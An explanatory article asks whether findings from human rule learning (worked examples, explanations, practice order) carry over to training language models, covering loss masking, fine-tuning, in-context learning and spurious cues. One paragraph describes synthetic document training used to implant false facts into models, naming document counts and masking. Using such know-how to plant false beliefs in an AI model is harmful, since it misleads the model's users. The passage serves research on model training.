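# Do findings from human rule learning carry over to training language models?

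## How people and language models are taught a rule

Research on rule learning asks how a learner gets from particular cases, or from an explanation, to a general rule that applies to new cases. Psychologists have studied this in people for decades, varying whether the teacher supplies an explanation, a solved problem, a correction or a test. Language models are programs that produce text by predicting it a small piece at a time, and developers now teach them with material that looks much the same. Some of the rules are for solving problems with a right answer, as in arithmetic, and others are for conduct, such as when a model should refuse a request. If findings about people held for models too, developers could draw on a large literature on teaching. Whether they hold depends on what counts as having learned a rule and on what training does to a model.

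### Fitting, retention and transfer

A rule is a general condition that determines the right answer or action in new cases. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, make this more exact by contrasting rules with similarity. Their example is the rule that anything furry that barks is a dog. A new animal either meets both conditions or does not, and its other features, such as size and colour, make no difference. A learner who relies on similarity compares the whole animal with remembered animals and gives it the label of the most similar one, and similarity is a matter of degree. A rule therefore requires a strict match, and its condition must be more abstract than the case being judged. A condition as detailed as the case would apply only to that case, and a learner with only such conditions would just be remembering individual cases.

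Take an invented rule. A shop charges £4 for delivery and waives the charge on orders of £50 or more, except that an order containing a battery always pays. (Exceptions of this sort are normal in human learning. Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994), in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, propose that people form simple rules and memorise the occasional exception.) A new clerk practises on four orders:

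- £20 of books: £4
- £80 of books: free
- £30 of toys: £4
- £90 of toys, with a battery: £4

The clerk could get all four practised cases right by knowing the rule, by remembering the four answers, or by wrongly believing that toys always incur a charge. Getting the practised cases right is called fitting, and it doesn't show which of these explains the clerk's answers. Testing the clerk on an order for £70 of toys with no battery can help distinguish them.

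*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) measures whether a learner generalises by rule or by similarity to examples. In its illustration, colour decides an object's name (green things are "dax", purple things "fep") and shape is irrelevant. The learner sees a green diamond, a purple circle and a purple diamond, and then has to name a green circle. A rule learner notices that "fep" covers both shapes, ignores shape and answers "dax", as people typically do. A similarity learner has no basis for choosing, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with a fep. The paper compares accuracy on this task with accuracy on a version in which circles never appear in training. A pure rule learner would do equally well on both. Standard neural networks did worse on the task with the purple circle, and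 the paper classes them as similarity-based. That result predates today's language models and does not settle how they generalise, but it shows why a good score on practised cases is weak evidence that a learner has acquired a rule.

Two further outcomes, retention and transfer, matter after practice ends. *Acquiring an Accurate Mental Model of Human Learning* (Pan and Bjork, 2020) defines retention as the maintenance of knowledge and skill over weeks, months or years. A clerk who quotes the right charge after a month's leave has retained the rule. Transfer is the ability to use knowledge and skill in situations unlike those of training. The clerk shows transfer by telling a customer with a £75 order that removing the £15 battery would make delivery free, because that kind of question never came up in practice.

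In people, performance during practice is a poor guide to learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which the two differed. In one from 1969, people practised climbing a ladder with either long or short rests. The group with long rests climbed better during training, but the group with short rests had caught up by a later test. Pan and Bjork add that in machines learning and performance are often the same thing, and give the example of a robot perfecting a grasp.

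A stored language model does not forget overnight, because nothing in it changes until somebody trains it again, but further training can make it lose what it learned. In *TELLME*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on financial news and then on medical abstracts. Its score on finance questions was 5.72% lower after the medical training than before it. Because retention depends mostly on time in people and on later training in models, the results of an experiment on one do not automatically apply to the other.

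### Effect size

Psychologists usually report how much a method helped as an effect size (*g*), which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, or spread, of scores within the groups. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (Rossiter, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which taught children read 20 words a minute, untaught children read 15, and the standard deviation is 10. The effect size is (20 − 15) ÷ 10 = 0.5. If the children's scores had varied more, with a standard deviation of 20, the same five-word difference would have given an effect size of 0.25.

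*Reporting on Findings Within Studies*, guidance from the What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews research for the US education department, gives a real example from a test of hearing the separate sounds in words. First-graders in a reading programme averaged 6.64 and a comparison group 5.58, with standard deviations of about 2.5. The effect size was 0.41, which would move an average comparison pupil up 16 percentile places. With only 74 pupils, the difference was not statistically significant, so a respectable effect size alone does not make a finding reliable.

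Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argues that effects which look small by the traditional benchmarks are large for programmes in real schools. The Center for Global Development reports that the median effect across Kraft's nearly 750 randomised trials was 0.1 and that only a tenth exceeded 0.47, so an effect of 0.41 would be high among them. Laboratory studies with narrow tests and similar participants can produce larger effect sizes simply because their scores vary less. Rossiter and colleagues found that one extra word a minute equalled between 0.03 and 0.55 standard deviations, depending on the study.

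This makes comparison with models awkward. Model experiments tend to report accuracy in percentage points, and their "group" is often a single model trained once or a few times. Reruns of one model can differ very little, so dividing by that spread could give a trivial gain a very large *g*. It is safer to compare the direction of an effect, and the conditions under which it appears, than its size.

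### What training does to a model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that comes next in the text. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss.

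Not every token has to count. Kim and colleagues write the loss with a switch for each token:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(x_i)\,\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the *i*-th of N tokens, and $x_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it. $\mathbb{1}(x_i)$ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if it does not, and K is the number of tokens that count. A token that does not count (a masked token) still influences the prediction of later tokens, but the model is not trained to produce it. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model trains on a vast body of ordinary text, and every token counts toward the loss.

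Supervised fine-tuning comes next, in which the model learns to reproduce given responses to given prompts. The loss is usually computed only on the response, as in *Command A* (2025), a technical report on the model of that name. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to answer, and that loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise questions. However, *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) computes loss on the instruction as well as the response. When Kim and colleagues included the questions in the loss on their own data, average accuracy on finance tests fell from 35.49 to 35.07, though one of the four models did slightly better.

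Synthetic document training uses the same format as pretraining, but with machine-written text. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), a language model wrote news articles, textbook passages and scripts that all took some fact for granted, and standard training used 10,000 documents for a single fact. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents, mixed in equal parts with ordinary text, and masked only a short tag at the start of each one. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), documents implant a fact by being consistent with each other and restating the fact clearly, while their realism matters little.

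In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts instead of learning from a target text. A program or another model scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In the simplest version, every token in an attempt gets the same push, up or down, in proportion to how far the attempt's score is from the average. The score doesn't show which step went wrong.

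### One rule as four lessons

A clerk and a model can each receive the delivery rule in four forms. The last two columns separate the training text used to compute the model's loss from the rest.

| Lesson | For the clerk | Model: no loss | Model: bears loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A supervisor states the rule and adds that carriers charge the shop extra for batteries. | A short tag at the head of the document | The whole of a help page: "Delivery is free from £50. Orders with a battery pay £4 at any total, because carriers charge us extra for them." |
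| Worked example | The clerk studies an £80 order with a battery, solved step by step. | "An order comes to £80 and includes a battery. What is the delivery charge?" | "£80 is over £50, which would make delivery free. But the order includes a battery, so the exception applies. The charge is £4." |
| Corrected attempt | The clerk answers "free" and the supervisor points out the battery. | The same question, followed by the wrong answer "Free" | "That is wrong. The order includes a battery, so the charge is £4." |
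| Test question | The clerk answers a new order from memory. | "An order comes to £65 and includes a battery. What is the delivery charge?" | "£4" |

The worked example follows the usual definition, which Lee and Anderson (2012) give in *Student Learning* as a problem statement, the steps of the solution and the final answer. When a model is trained on that row, nearly all the loss comes from the reasoning and very little from "£4", because the reasoning has more tokens. A developer could also put the explanation in the model's input when the model is used, without changing the weights. This is called in-context learning, while training on the explanation is called in-weight learning.

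When a lesson for a model includes a corrected attempt, the trainer has to choose which text the loss covers, a choice that a supervisor correcting a clerk doesn't face. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) computes the loss on every assistant turn in conversation data. With that setting, the wrong answer "Free" would be a target, and the lesson would train the mistake along with the correction. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) avoids this by keeping wrong responses in the context and computing the loss only on the closing verdict that they fail.

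The likeness is weakest for the test question. The clerk has to come up with an answer, and the effort of retrieving it may be what helps memory later (the testing effect). In supervised fine-tuning, the model doesn't have to produce an answer, because the training text already contains "£4" and the program only measures the probability the model assigned to it. Reinforcement learning is closer because the model makes its own attempt, but it receives a score rather than the right answer.

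Differences in masking can also spoil a comparison between teaching methods. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of mathematics in Bangla, trained small models on the same problems with either the answer alone or the answer and a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before answering. It masked the prompt in both conditions because otherwise the effect of masking could not have been separated from the effect of the teaching method.

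### When a finding carries over

A finding about people can hold for models in a weaker or a stronger sense, and three standards separate them.

If worked examples improve transfer in clerks, they also improve it in models. One comparison in clerks and one in models are enough to check this.

**It helps under the same conditions.** Human findings often hold only under some conditions. Lee and Anderson describe a 1992 experiment by Valerie Shute in which some learners were given the principles of electricity and others had to work them out. Neither group learned more on average, but abler learners gained more factual knowledge from working out the principles, and weaker learners gained more from being given them. A single model that does better with the rule stated would match at most half of that result. Checking whether the finding carries over requires varying the learner, for instance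 by training weaker and stronger models.

**It helps for the same reason.** Hahn and Chater distinguish following a rule from behaving in a way that fits its description. Planets move as Newton's laws describe without consulting them, whereas a motorist stops at a red light because they know the rule. Two learners can likewise show the same benefit for different reasons. To find out whether they do, an experimenter has to change the ingredient thought to cause the benefit.

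Suppose that clerks who see only orders and charges get 60% of new orders right, and clerks who study worked examples get 75%. A model trained on the same two sets of material gets the same scores, and the advantage of worked examples shrinks with practice for both the clerks and the model. Now the experimenter replaces the reasoning in every example with a passage of equal length about the shop's opening hours. The clerks drop back to 60%, because the steps had been drawing their attention to the battery. The model only drops to 74%. Its gain came from something other than the content of the steps, perhaps from the extra text it now writes before answering. Matched masking like that in *MathShikkha* would not have exposed this, since the examples with reasoning still contain many more loss-bearing tokens than the bare answers. A developer who saw only the matching scores and practice effects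 might spend time making the steps clearer, which would not improve the model.

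## Learning from context and learning in weights

A rule learned in context lasts only while it stays in the model's input, whereas in-weight learning builds up through many small adjustments and stays with the model. A person in a psychology experiment may well be doing something like both, holding the last few examples in mind while slowly forming habits. Researchers therefore have to choose which kind of model learning to compare with a human finding, and that choice can reverse the answer about whether the finding carries over. One theory of how people learn categories offers a guide, because it describes two kinds of learning in people too.

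### Two learning systems in people

In a typical category-learning experiment, people see labeled items and then label items themselves. Psychologists call a category rule-based if it has a short verbal rule, such as "short, steep lines are in A". In information-integration categories, the learner has to combine several features in a way that is hard to put into words. *Optimal sequencing during category learning* (Noh, Yan and colleagues, 2016) gives a painter's style as an everyday example.

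On the dual-system account, which Noh and colleagues set out to test, people learn the two kinds of category with different parts of the brain. A system in the frontal lobes forms rules and tests them against examples. It needs deliberate attention and working memory, the ability to keep a few things in mind at once. A second system, in a deeper region called the striatum, gradually links items to responses and needs neither. People start by looking for a rule, and the second system takes over only when the categories require it.

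Critics think one system may be enough. *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) summarises their argument that similarity to known items, combined with selective attention, explains most of the results more simply. Someone who compares whole lines but attends almost only to length will sort them much like someone following a rule about length. Supporters of two systems point to differences in performance that appear with one kind of category but not the other. Young children, for instance, seem to struggle with rule-based categories but can do as well as adults when the members of a category merely resemble each other. Brain scans give less support for two systems, since many of the same regions are active for both kinds of category.

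This dispute has limited importance for models because the comparison only requires two kinds of learning with different strengths, and a single system could have both.

### Blocked and interleaved practice

If people have two kinds of learning, the best order for practice may depend on the type of category. Blocked practice presents all the examples of one category before moving on to the next, while interleaved practice mixes the categories. Noh and colleagues expected blocking to help with rule-based categories, because learners can work on one rule at a time. They expected interleaving to help with information-integration categories, because it makes rules harder to test, so people give up on testing them sooner.

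In the first experiment, 132 people looked at 64 lines, one for every combination of eight lengths and eight angles. Each line appeared for 3.5 seconds with one of four labels. In the rule-based version, a category might contain all the short, steep lines. In the information-integration version, the experimenters rotated the category boundaries by 45 degrees, which kept the categories mathematically equivalent but ruled out any simple description. The participants then labelled all 64 lines without feedback.

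With rule-based categories, people got 55% right after blocked practice and 46% after interleaved practice. With information-integration categories, they got 55% after blocked practice and 61% after interleaved practice. Guessing would have given 25%. Neither difference was statistically significant by itself, but the reversal between the two kinds of category was. A second experiment, with 192 people and more complicated pictures, gave the same pattern. When Noh and colleagues pooled their data, blocking had an advantage of 7 percentage points for rule-based categories, and interleaving had an advantage of 5 points for information-integration categories. The margin of error on the second figure only just excluded zero.

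These effects are small, and people were tested right after practice on lines they had already studied, so the test measured fitting more than retention or transfer. Noh and colleagues also warn against expecting blocking to help with every rule. They used four categories to strain working memory, and they think interleaving might be useful when there are only one or two. Other researchers explain order effects by how hard the categories are to tell apart. In their view, interleaving helps most when categories are similar, because it puts contrasting examples side by side. That can't explain the reversal here, since the categories were equally hard to tell apart in both versions, but both explanations could be partly right.

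Dekker, Otto and Summerfield (2022) tested transfer more directly. People learned by trial and error where coloured animals belonged on a grid, with the colour giving one coordinate and the animal the other. They practised 9 of the 25 combinations and were then tested on the remaining 16. Russin and colleagues report that 47 of 58 people generalised when they saw one colour on every animal and then one animal in every colour (or the reverse). When the same kind of examples came in mixed order, 36 of 60 generalised.

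### One network that learns both ways

Russin and colleagues asked whether a single network could produce both order effects. They adapted the line task for a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Each of the 64 items combined two features, each with eight possible values, and belonged to category A or B. One feature decided the category in the rule-like version, while both did in the rotated version. The network received 32 labelled items, either blocked or interleaved, and was tested on the other 32. The two versions and two orders formed a 2×2 design.

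The researchers first trained new networks on the task through their weights alone. They then trained other networks to learn from context, a process called meta-training, using 12,000 small category tasks. Each task had its own pair of features and 32 labelled examples in the input. Because the labels changed from task to task, answers from earlier tasks were little help, and the networks had to learn to work out the categories from the examples. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the networks new tasks.

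The networks' scores below come from an earlier version of the study, Russin, Pavlick and Frank's *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (2024). The human scores in the first row come from Noh and colleagues' first experiment.

| Learner | Items tested | Rule-like, blocked | Rule-like, interleaved | Rotated, blocked | Rotated, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
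| People | Studied | 55% | 46% | 55% | 61% |
| Network, weights only | Studied | 50% | 100% | 50% | 97.9% |
| Network, context only | New | 99.1% | 88.9% | 70.9% | 62.8% |

With weight training alone, interleaving worked much better than blocking in both versions. A network that trained on A and then on B lost what it had learned about A, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. People, however, do better with blocking when there is a simple rule. The networks that learned from context also did better with blocking on rule-like tasks, and rotated tasks were much harder for them.

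However, the blocking advantage came from the meta-training. All 12,000 practice tasks were rule-like and blocked, so the networks did best on that kind of task in that order. When Russin and colleagues meta-trained networks on rotated versions of the animal task instead, the blocking advantage moved to the rotated tasks. The advantage depended on whether a task was familiar, and rule-like tasks had it only because the first networks had practised them. Noh and colleagues explain the human effect by limited working memory, but that can't be the cause here, because a transformer has no fixed limit of that kind. The networks also had only two categories to learn, the situation in which Noh and colleagues thought interleaving might help people.

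In the last stage, Russin and colleagues kept training the weights of the meta-trained networks. Success in context now limited weight change, because a network that already gives the right label a high probability has almost no loss. This is roughly what happened with blocked, rule-like tasks. On rotated tasks the networks made more mistakes, which produced larger weight changes, and forgetting returned. The networks ended up answering 61.8% of the studied items correctly after blocked training and 100% after interleaved training.

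One network had now shown both human order effects, but its results match the human ones less closely than they seem to. In the earlier version's main analysis, the rule-like scores are for new items before any weight change, while the rotated scores are for studied items after the weights had changed. People took the same kind of test in both conditions. The network's blocking advantage on rule-like tasks was also temporary, because weight training soon brought interleaved performance up to the same level.

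The two kinds of learning differed more sharply on the animal task. Networks trained only through their weights learned all nine studied combinations when practice was interleaved, but failed on the 16 new ones. After meta-training, with their weights frozen, the networks placed every new combination correctly when the examples were blocked, but 23.3% when the examples were interleaved. That gap is far wider than the gap between the two groups of people in Dekker and colleagues' study.

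The link between errors and weight change also creates a trade-off between flexibility and retention. Russin and colleagues randomly blocked the networks' access to individual examples in the input to mimic a heavier load on working memory. The networks generalised less well and made more mistakes, which changed their weights more. They then did better on a test with no examples in the input. People who learn under a heavier memory load also take longer to learn and remember more afterwards. In Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025), Michael Frank, one of the researchers, attributes this to errors, which prompt the brain to update long-term memory.

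A model's trainer can set the order of examples in the input separately from the order of the training updates. A teacher has less freedom, because the order in which a person sees examples affects both what they have in mind and what they store in long-term memory. When Russin and colleagues blocked the examples in the input and interleaved the updates, their networks generalised well on the rule-like animal task and didn't forget. When they interleaved the examples and blocked the updates, the networks generalised poorly and forgot.

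### Finding rules from context in language models

Those networks had been trained on tasks designed for the purpose. Russin and colleagues tested ordinary language models by giving a text version of the animal task to Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. The nine examples were in the input, and the weights didn't change. Llama 2 placed 93.9% of the new combinations correctly when the examples were blocked and 83.0% when they were interleaved. GPT-3.5 scored 96.3% and 78.8%, though with only 80 answers in each condition the difference wasn't statistically significant. On the rotated version, Llama 2 got about 24% right and GPT-3.5 almost none.

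Nobody had trained these language models specifically to benefit from blocking. The researchers suspect that the advantage comes from the way people write, since readers can often draw the right inference by taking consecutive examples together. At least one language model shows the human advantage for blocked practice when it learns a rule from context. The researchers did not fine-tune either model, so the result doesn't extend to in-weight learning. Their evidence on in-weight learning comes from small networks trained only through their weights, and it favours interleaving even when there is a simple rule. Sorting fine-tuning data by category, as the human finding might suggest, could therefore make a model worse.

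In-context learning is the better comparison for experiments in which people discover a rule within a single session. Studies of what people still know weeks later have to be compared with in-weight learning, because what a model learns in context is lost once the input is gone.

A second study supports the comparison between in-context learning and human rule-finding. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, adapted a task that psychologists had already used with people. The learner sees sets of up to five shapes that differ in size, colour and form, and has to work out what makes an object "wudsy". An object might be wudsy if it is blue, if it is blue or small but not both, or if it is the only medium-sized object in its set. After each set, the learner sees the correct labels. Some rules take longer to learn than others, and people make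 characteristic mistakes along the way, so researchers can compare models with people on learning speed and mistakes as well as overall score.

Until then, Bayesian programs had best predicted people's answers. Such a program combines logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not" into possible rules and scores each rule against the examples. Across four experiments, Loo and colleagues found that language models fitted the human answers at least as well, although nobody had built logical operations into them. The language models also made different predictions from the Bayesian programs about which rules a learner would infer, so they are probably not just carrying out the same procedure in another form. The match is only in behaviour, but it is closer than a shared order effect because it covers the course of learning as well as the result.

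### How far each kind of learning generalises

Order effects don't show how much a model can do with what it has learned. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave a model the same material either in its input or as fine-tuning data. They made up the facts so that the model's pretraining data could not have included them. Most of their experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

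One experiment by Lampinen and colleagues tested the reversal curse, Berglund and colleagues' finding that a model fine-tuned on a statement like "B's mother is A" could not answer "Who is A's son?" They used the earlier team's data on fictional celebrities to train the model on sentences that gave a name and then a description, and tested whether it could pick the name that went with a description. The fine-tuned model got almost none right, which is worse than guessing, because it always preferred other names it had learned to produce during training. With the whole dataset in its input, the model got nearly all of them right. The way training works helps explain the failure, since learning to predict a description from a name does nothing directly to make the name more probable after the description.

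The gap was smaller when the facts were related. Lampinen and colleagues invented a world of 110 categories of animals and objects, based on real ones but with nonsense names, and described it in 2,200 short articles. In-context learning did better than fine-tuning on reversals and on conclusions that combined two facts. But fine-tuning still did better than chance on reversals, possibly because other facts supported the same answer. For example, a model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" could use the second fact as well as the first to connect eagles with birds. When the articles gave only one fact about a category, both methods did poorly.

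The test closest to a rule for solving problems used "derivatoids", a made-up operation on mathematical expressions that loosely resembles differentiation. The model had to turn $b^x$ into $x^b$, for instance, and follow a special rule for products. The test included combinations of expressions that training had not covered. In-context learning was better with few examples, while fine-tuning improved with more. Surprisingly, new combinations were about as easy as practised ones. Lampinen and colleagues call these results preliminary, but they suggest that fine-tuning needed more examples and had no special difficulty applying the rules to new combinations.

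They also improved fine-tuning by having a language model read the training material in context and write out reversals and other inferences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on this enlarged set often did better than in-context learning. The weights could evidently store the reversed facts, but ordinary fine-tuning had not put them there. Splitting the enlarged set's documents into single sentences improved results further, possibly because a model learns less from a sentence when the text before it already makes it likely.

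The advantage of context has exceptions. Fine-tuning beat in-context learning on some tests with a smaller version of Gemini. In-context performance also fell considerably when nonsense words replaced the celebrities' names.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) got a different result in a later comparison, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They taught artificial grammars to 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters by showing them strings of symbols that followed a grammar, with no instructions. They tested whether each model gave new valid strings a higher probability than invalid strings one edit away. Fine-tuning usually worked better than learning from context. With 512 or more examples, it brought every model close to a perfect score, while the models varied widely in how well they learned from context. When the researchers changed the grammar, the two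 methods did equally well, and both worked only on the grammar closest to the original.

Ghosh and colleagues attribute earlier disagreements partly to unfair comparisons, in which one method had more examples or a larger model, or fine-tuning stopped after a single pass through the data. Their own disagreement with Lampinen and colleagues probably has more to do with what each study tested. A new string from a known grammar is another case of the same pattern, like a new order for the clerk to price, whereas a reversal requires the learner to use a known fact in a way that never came up in training. Fine-tuning could therefore work better than learning from context for teaching a model to price new orders, but worse for preparing it to answer a customer who asks whether taking out the battery would help.

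### Rules the model already knows, and rules that don't apply

In-weight learning does not always correspond to the human system whose knowledge people can't put into words. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) found that a model fine-tuned only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could afterwards describe the function. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied what such training changes, using functions such as $f(x) = 3x + 2$. They found that the training often had the effect of adding a single fixed vector, or list of numbers, to the model's internal activity, and that training only such a vector gave the model the same ability. They suggest that the model already had the concept and that training only steered the model towards it. If so, the result is little evidence of how a model learns a rule that is new to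 it. Derivatoids avoid this problem because Lampinen and colleagues designed them to be unfamiliar.

A different weakness of in-context learning is that models follow the examples too readily. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models several examples of a false rule in a subject such as physics or history. The wording hinted that the rule was somebody's personal theory or an unsupported revision, and the final question called for the real rule. Among answers that matched either rule, 55% of GPT-5.6 Sol's followed the real one, compared with 14% to 45% for five other recent models.

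Models that were better at learning from context were no better at following the real rule. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model that Li and colleagues tested, accuracy on an ordinary test of in-context learning rose from 45% to 72%, but the share of answers following the real rule fell from 28% to 24%. Removing the examples raised that share by 30 percentage points on average. The models had correctly worked out the rule in the examples but used it where it didn't apply.

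Training could reduce the problem. Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on a mix of cases where the examples' rule applied and cases where it didn't, computing the loss only on the final answer. The rate at which the models followed the real rule rose by about 9 points on average, and they also improved at ordinary in-context learning. Training the weights had changed how these models used their input, just as meta-training had given Russin and colleagues' networks their preference for blocked examples.

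## Explaining why an answer is right

A supervisor who tells a clerk that delivery costs £4 for an £80 order with a battery can add that the battery makes the order an exception to free delivery. This explanation connects the answer to the rule and draws attention to the feature that decides the case. A developer can do much the same for a model by fine-tuning it on answers with explanations. In both cases, the explanation covers why the answer is right, but not why the shop has the rule.

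### Explanations added to worked examples

Psychologists call a teacher's explanations "instructional explanations" and often test them alongside worked examples. A worked example in probability might multiply 1/6 by 1/6 to get the chance of throwing two sixes. An instructional explanation would add that multiplying is right because neither throw affects the other. A 2010 meta-analysis of 21 such experiments found that the explanations brought only a minimal benefit. They helped more with conceptual knowledge, such as why one multiplies, than with procedural knowledge, such as how to do the calculation. They were also not necessarily better than other ways of getting learners to think about an example, such as asking them to explain it to themselves.

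Part of the reason is that everyone in these experiments had a full solution to study, so learners who could see from it why each step was right had little to gain from an explanation. Supplied explanations can also lead learners to explain less to themselves, and in one computer-based course they were sometimes harmful.

Another problem is that learners don't make much use of explanations. Even motivated learners may read them superficially and just repeat them, so a clerk could recite the sentence about batteries and still not check the next order for one. Renkl (2001) studied a probability course in which learners could ask for help with worked examples. The first request showed them the underlying principle, and the next gave a longer explanation of how it applied. This help had proved only moderately effective, so Renkl looked for shortcomings in how learners used the explanations. In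 LearnLab's *Does learning from examples improved tutored problem solving?*, students also did better on later homework about electric fields after explaining the material to themselves than after reading someone else's explanation.

A model in training has less opportunity than a person to skip an explanation. If the explanation counts toward the loss, the model is trained to predict every word of it. It could still learn to produce the words without using them to answer.

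### Choosing between rules that fit the same cases

Early evidence that explanations can change what a machine learns comes from agents, programs that learn by reinforcement learning to act in a simulated world. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, placed agents in a room with four objects and rewarded them for choosing the odd one out. (Lampinen later led the derivatoid experiments too, with a different team.)

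One experiment used ambiguous training. The right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn the full reward by attending to any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture, so the agent's choice showed which feature it had learned to use. The clerk's four practice orders were ambiguous in the same way.

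Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature for them to learn. Other agents also learned to produce short explanations that mentioned only one feature, for instance that an object was right because its shape was unique. These agents chose by the feature in their explanations more than 85% of the time. The rewards were the same for every agent, and none received explanations during the test.

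The explanations worked by changing what the agents kept track of. Each agent used a single memory both to choose actions and to produce explanations. To predict words about shape, an agent had to store information about shape in that memory, and it could then use that information to choose actions.

Lampinen and colleagues used other versions of the odd-one-out task to check whether any extra prediction task would have helped as much. Agents gained nothing from explanations drawn at random from all those possible in any room. When the explanations fitted the room but not what the agent was doing, agents learned the basic task more slowly and failed to learn a harder task in which they had to experiment to find the relevant feature. Training agents to reconstruct the whole image was no substitute either, even though an image contains far more information than a sentence. Each condition had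 only a few training runs, but the differences were large.

The agents had to receive explanations differently from people. Giving them explanations as input, the closest equivalent to a person reading them, did not help, and it interfered with learning when the agents also had to produce explanations. The agents also started with no knowledge of language and needed many similar explanations, whereas a person can learn from one.

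### Fine-tuning against misleading cues

The same kind of ambiguity arises when a language model's training data contain a spurious cue, a feature that accompanies the right answer but isn't a reason for it. Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) created such data on purpose in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. In their illustration, every offensive social media post in the training data mentions a username and no harmless post does. A model can then get every training example right by looking for usernames.

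The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on sets of 1,000 examples, training it to give either only the answer or an explanation followed by the answer. People wrote the explanations, such as "The children must be present to see them smiling and waving". The training examples had an artificial link between a cue and the answer, which the test examples lacked. The table gives the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy, averaged over four cues: the length of the text, the tense of its first verb, whether its first noun was plural, and whether it belonged to a cluster of similar texts.

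| Task | No cue, answer only | No cue, with explanation | Cue, answer only | Cue, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which sentence makes more sense? | 97.0% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 91.7% |
| Is this claim true? | 84.2% | 85.0% | 69.1% | 79.1% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 91.6% | 89.2% | 71.4% | 84.4% |
| Is this post offensive? | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.9% | 70.4% |

Explanations helped most where the cue had lowered accuracy most. Without a cue, they lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks. The smallest GPT-3 model then lost 13.2 points on average, perhaps because it wrote poor explanations. When Ludan and colleagues weakened one cue on the third task, explanations gave better results than answers alone only if the correlation between cue and answer was above about 0.8. Cues in real data may well be weaker than that.

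Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied cues that occur naturally. For instance, in a standard dataset on whether one sentence follows from another, the word "nobody" tends to appear when the sentences contradict each other. Explanations made most of their models less dependent on such cues when there were few training examples, but often made the models more dependent on them when there were many. Results on commonsense questions were less consistent. Ludan and colleagues used only 1,000 examples, which is in the range where Ross and colleagues also tended to see a benefit. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), which used a different training method, found that supplied reasons gave the best results on three datasets with spurious features, and at different dataset sizes.

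These gains look much larger than the benefit people get from instructional explanations, but the baselines differ. People without explanations still had worked examples, which show what matters in each problem, whereas the models had only answers, so they could rely on the cue.

### Explanations added to a model's worked solutions

*Show Me How It's Done* (Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the human comparison, although what it calls "explanations" are worked solutions. Its problems combine several operations, as in MIN(5, 20, MAX(12, 26, MED(1, 23, SUM(15, 27, 1)))). The solver works from the inside out. The sum of 15, 27 and 1 is 43, but only the last digit counts, so the result is 3. The median of 1, 3 and 23 is 3, the maximum of 12, 26 and 3 is 26, and the minimum of 5, 20 and 26 is 5.

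Ballout and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of the T5 model on 98,000 such problems. Medium-length solutions showed each operation, its numbers and its result. Long solutions also gave reasons in words, for instance that the last digit is the answer because the sum is modular. Comparing the two therefore comes close to testing what an explanation adds to a worked example.

Three of the four models scored over 99% with medium solutions, and longer solutions made almost no difference. Only the smallest model, with 60 million parameters, benefited from the longer solutions, improving from 82.2% to 87.8%. Two other kinds of model did worse with long solutions, which the researchers attributed to difficulty producing long outputs. Like most people in the pooled experiments, the larger models gained little from an explanation once they had the steps, but their scores were already nearly perfect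 and had little room to improve.

Including the steps in training made a big difference. All four models scored about 65% when they learned from answers alone. The 770-million-parameter model learned as much from 2,000 problems with steps as from 98,000 without. On problems longer than those in training, it scored 91.2% when trained with steps and 63.5% when trained without them. But steps did not help models trained on numbers up to 9 handle numbers up to 29. Ballout and colleagues did not test meaningless text of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the steps' content.

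### Replacing explanations with irrelevant text

A model could gain from explanations in three ways. It could learn from their content. It could benefit from writing extra tokens before the answer, because each token gives the network another round of computation. Or having more to learn than the answers could stop it from fitting its training examples too closely, an effect called regularisation. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text, like the passage about the shop's opening hours, helps separate these causes.

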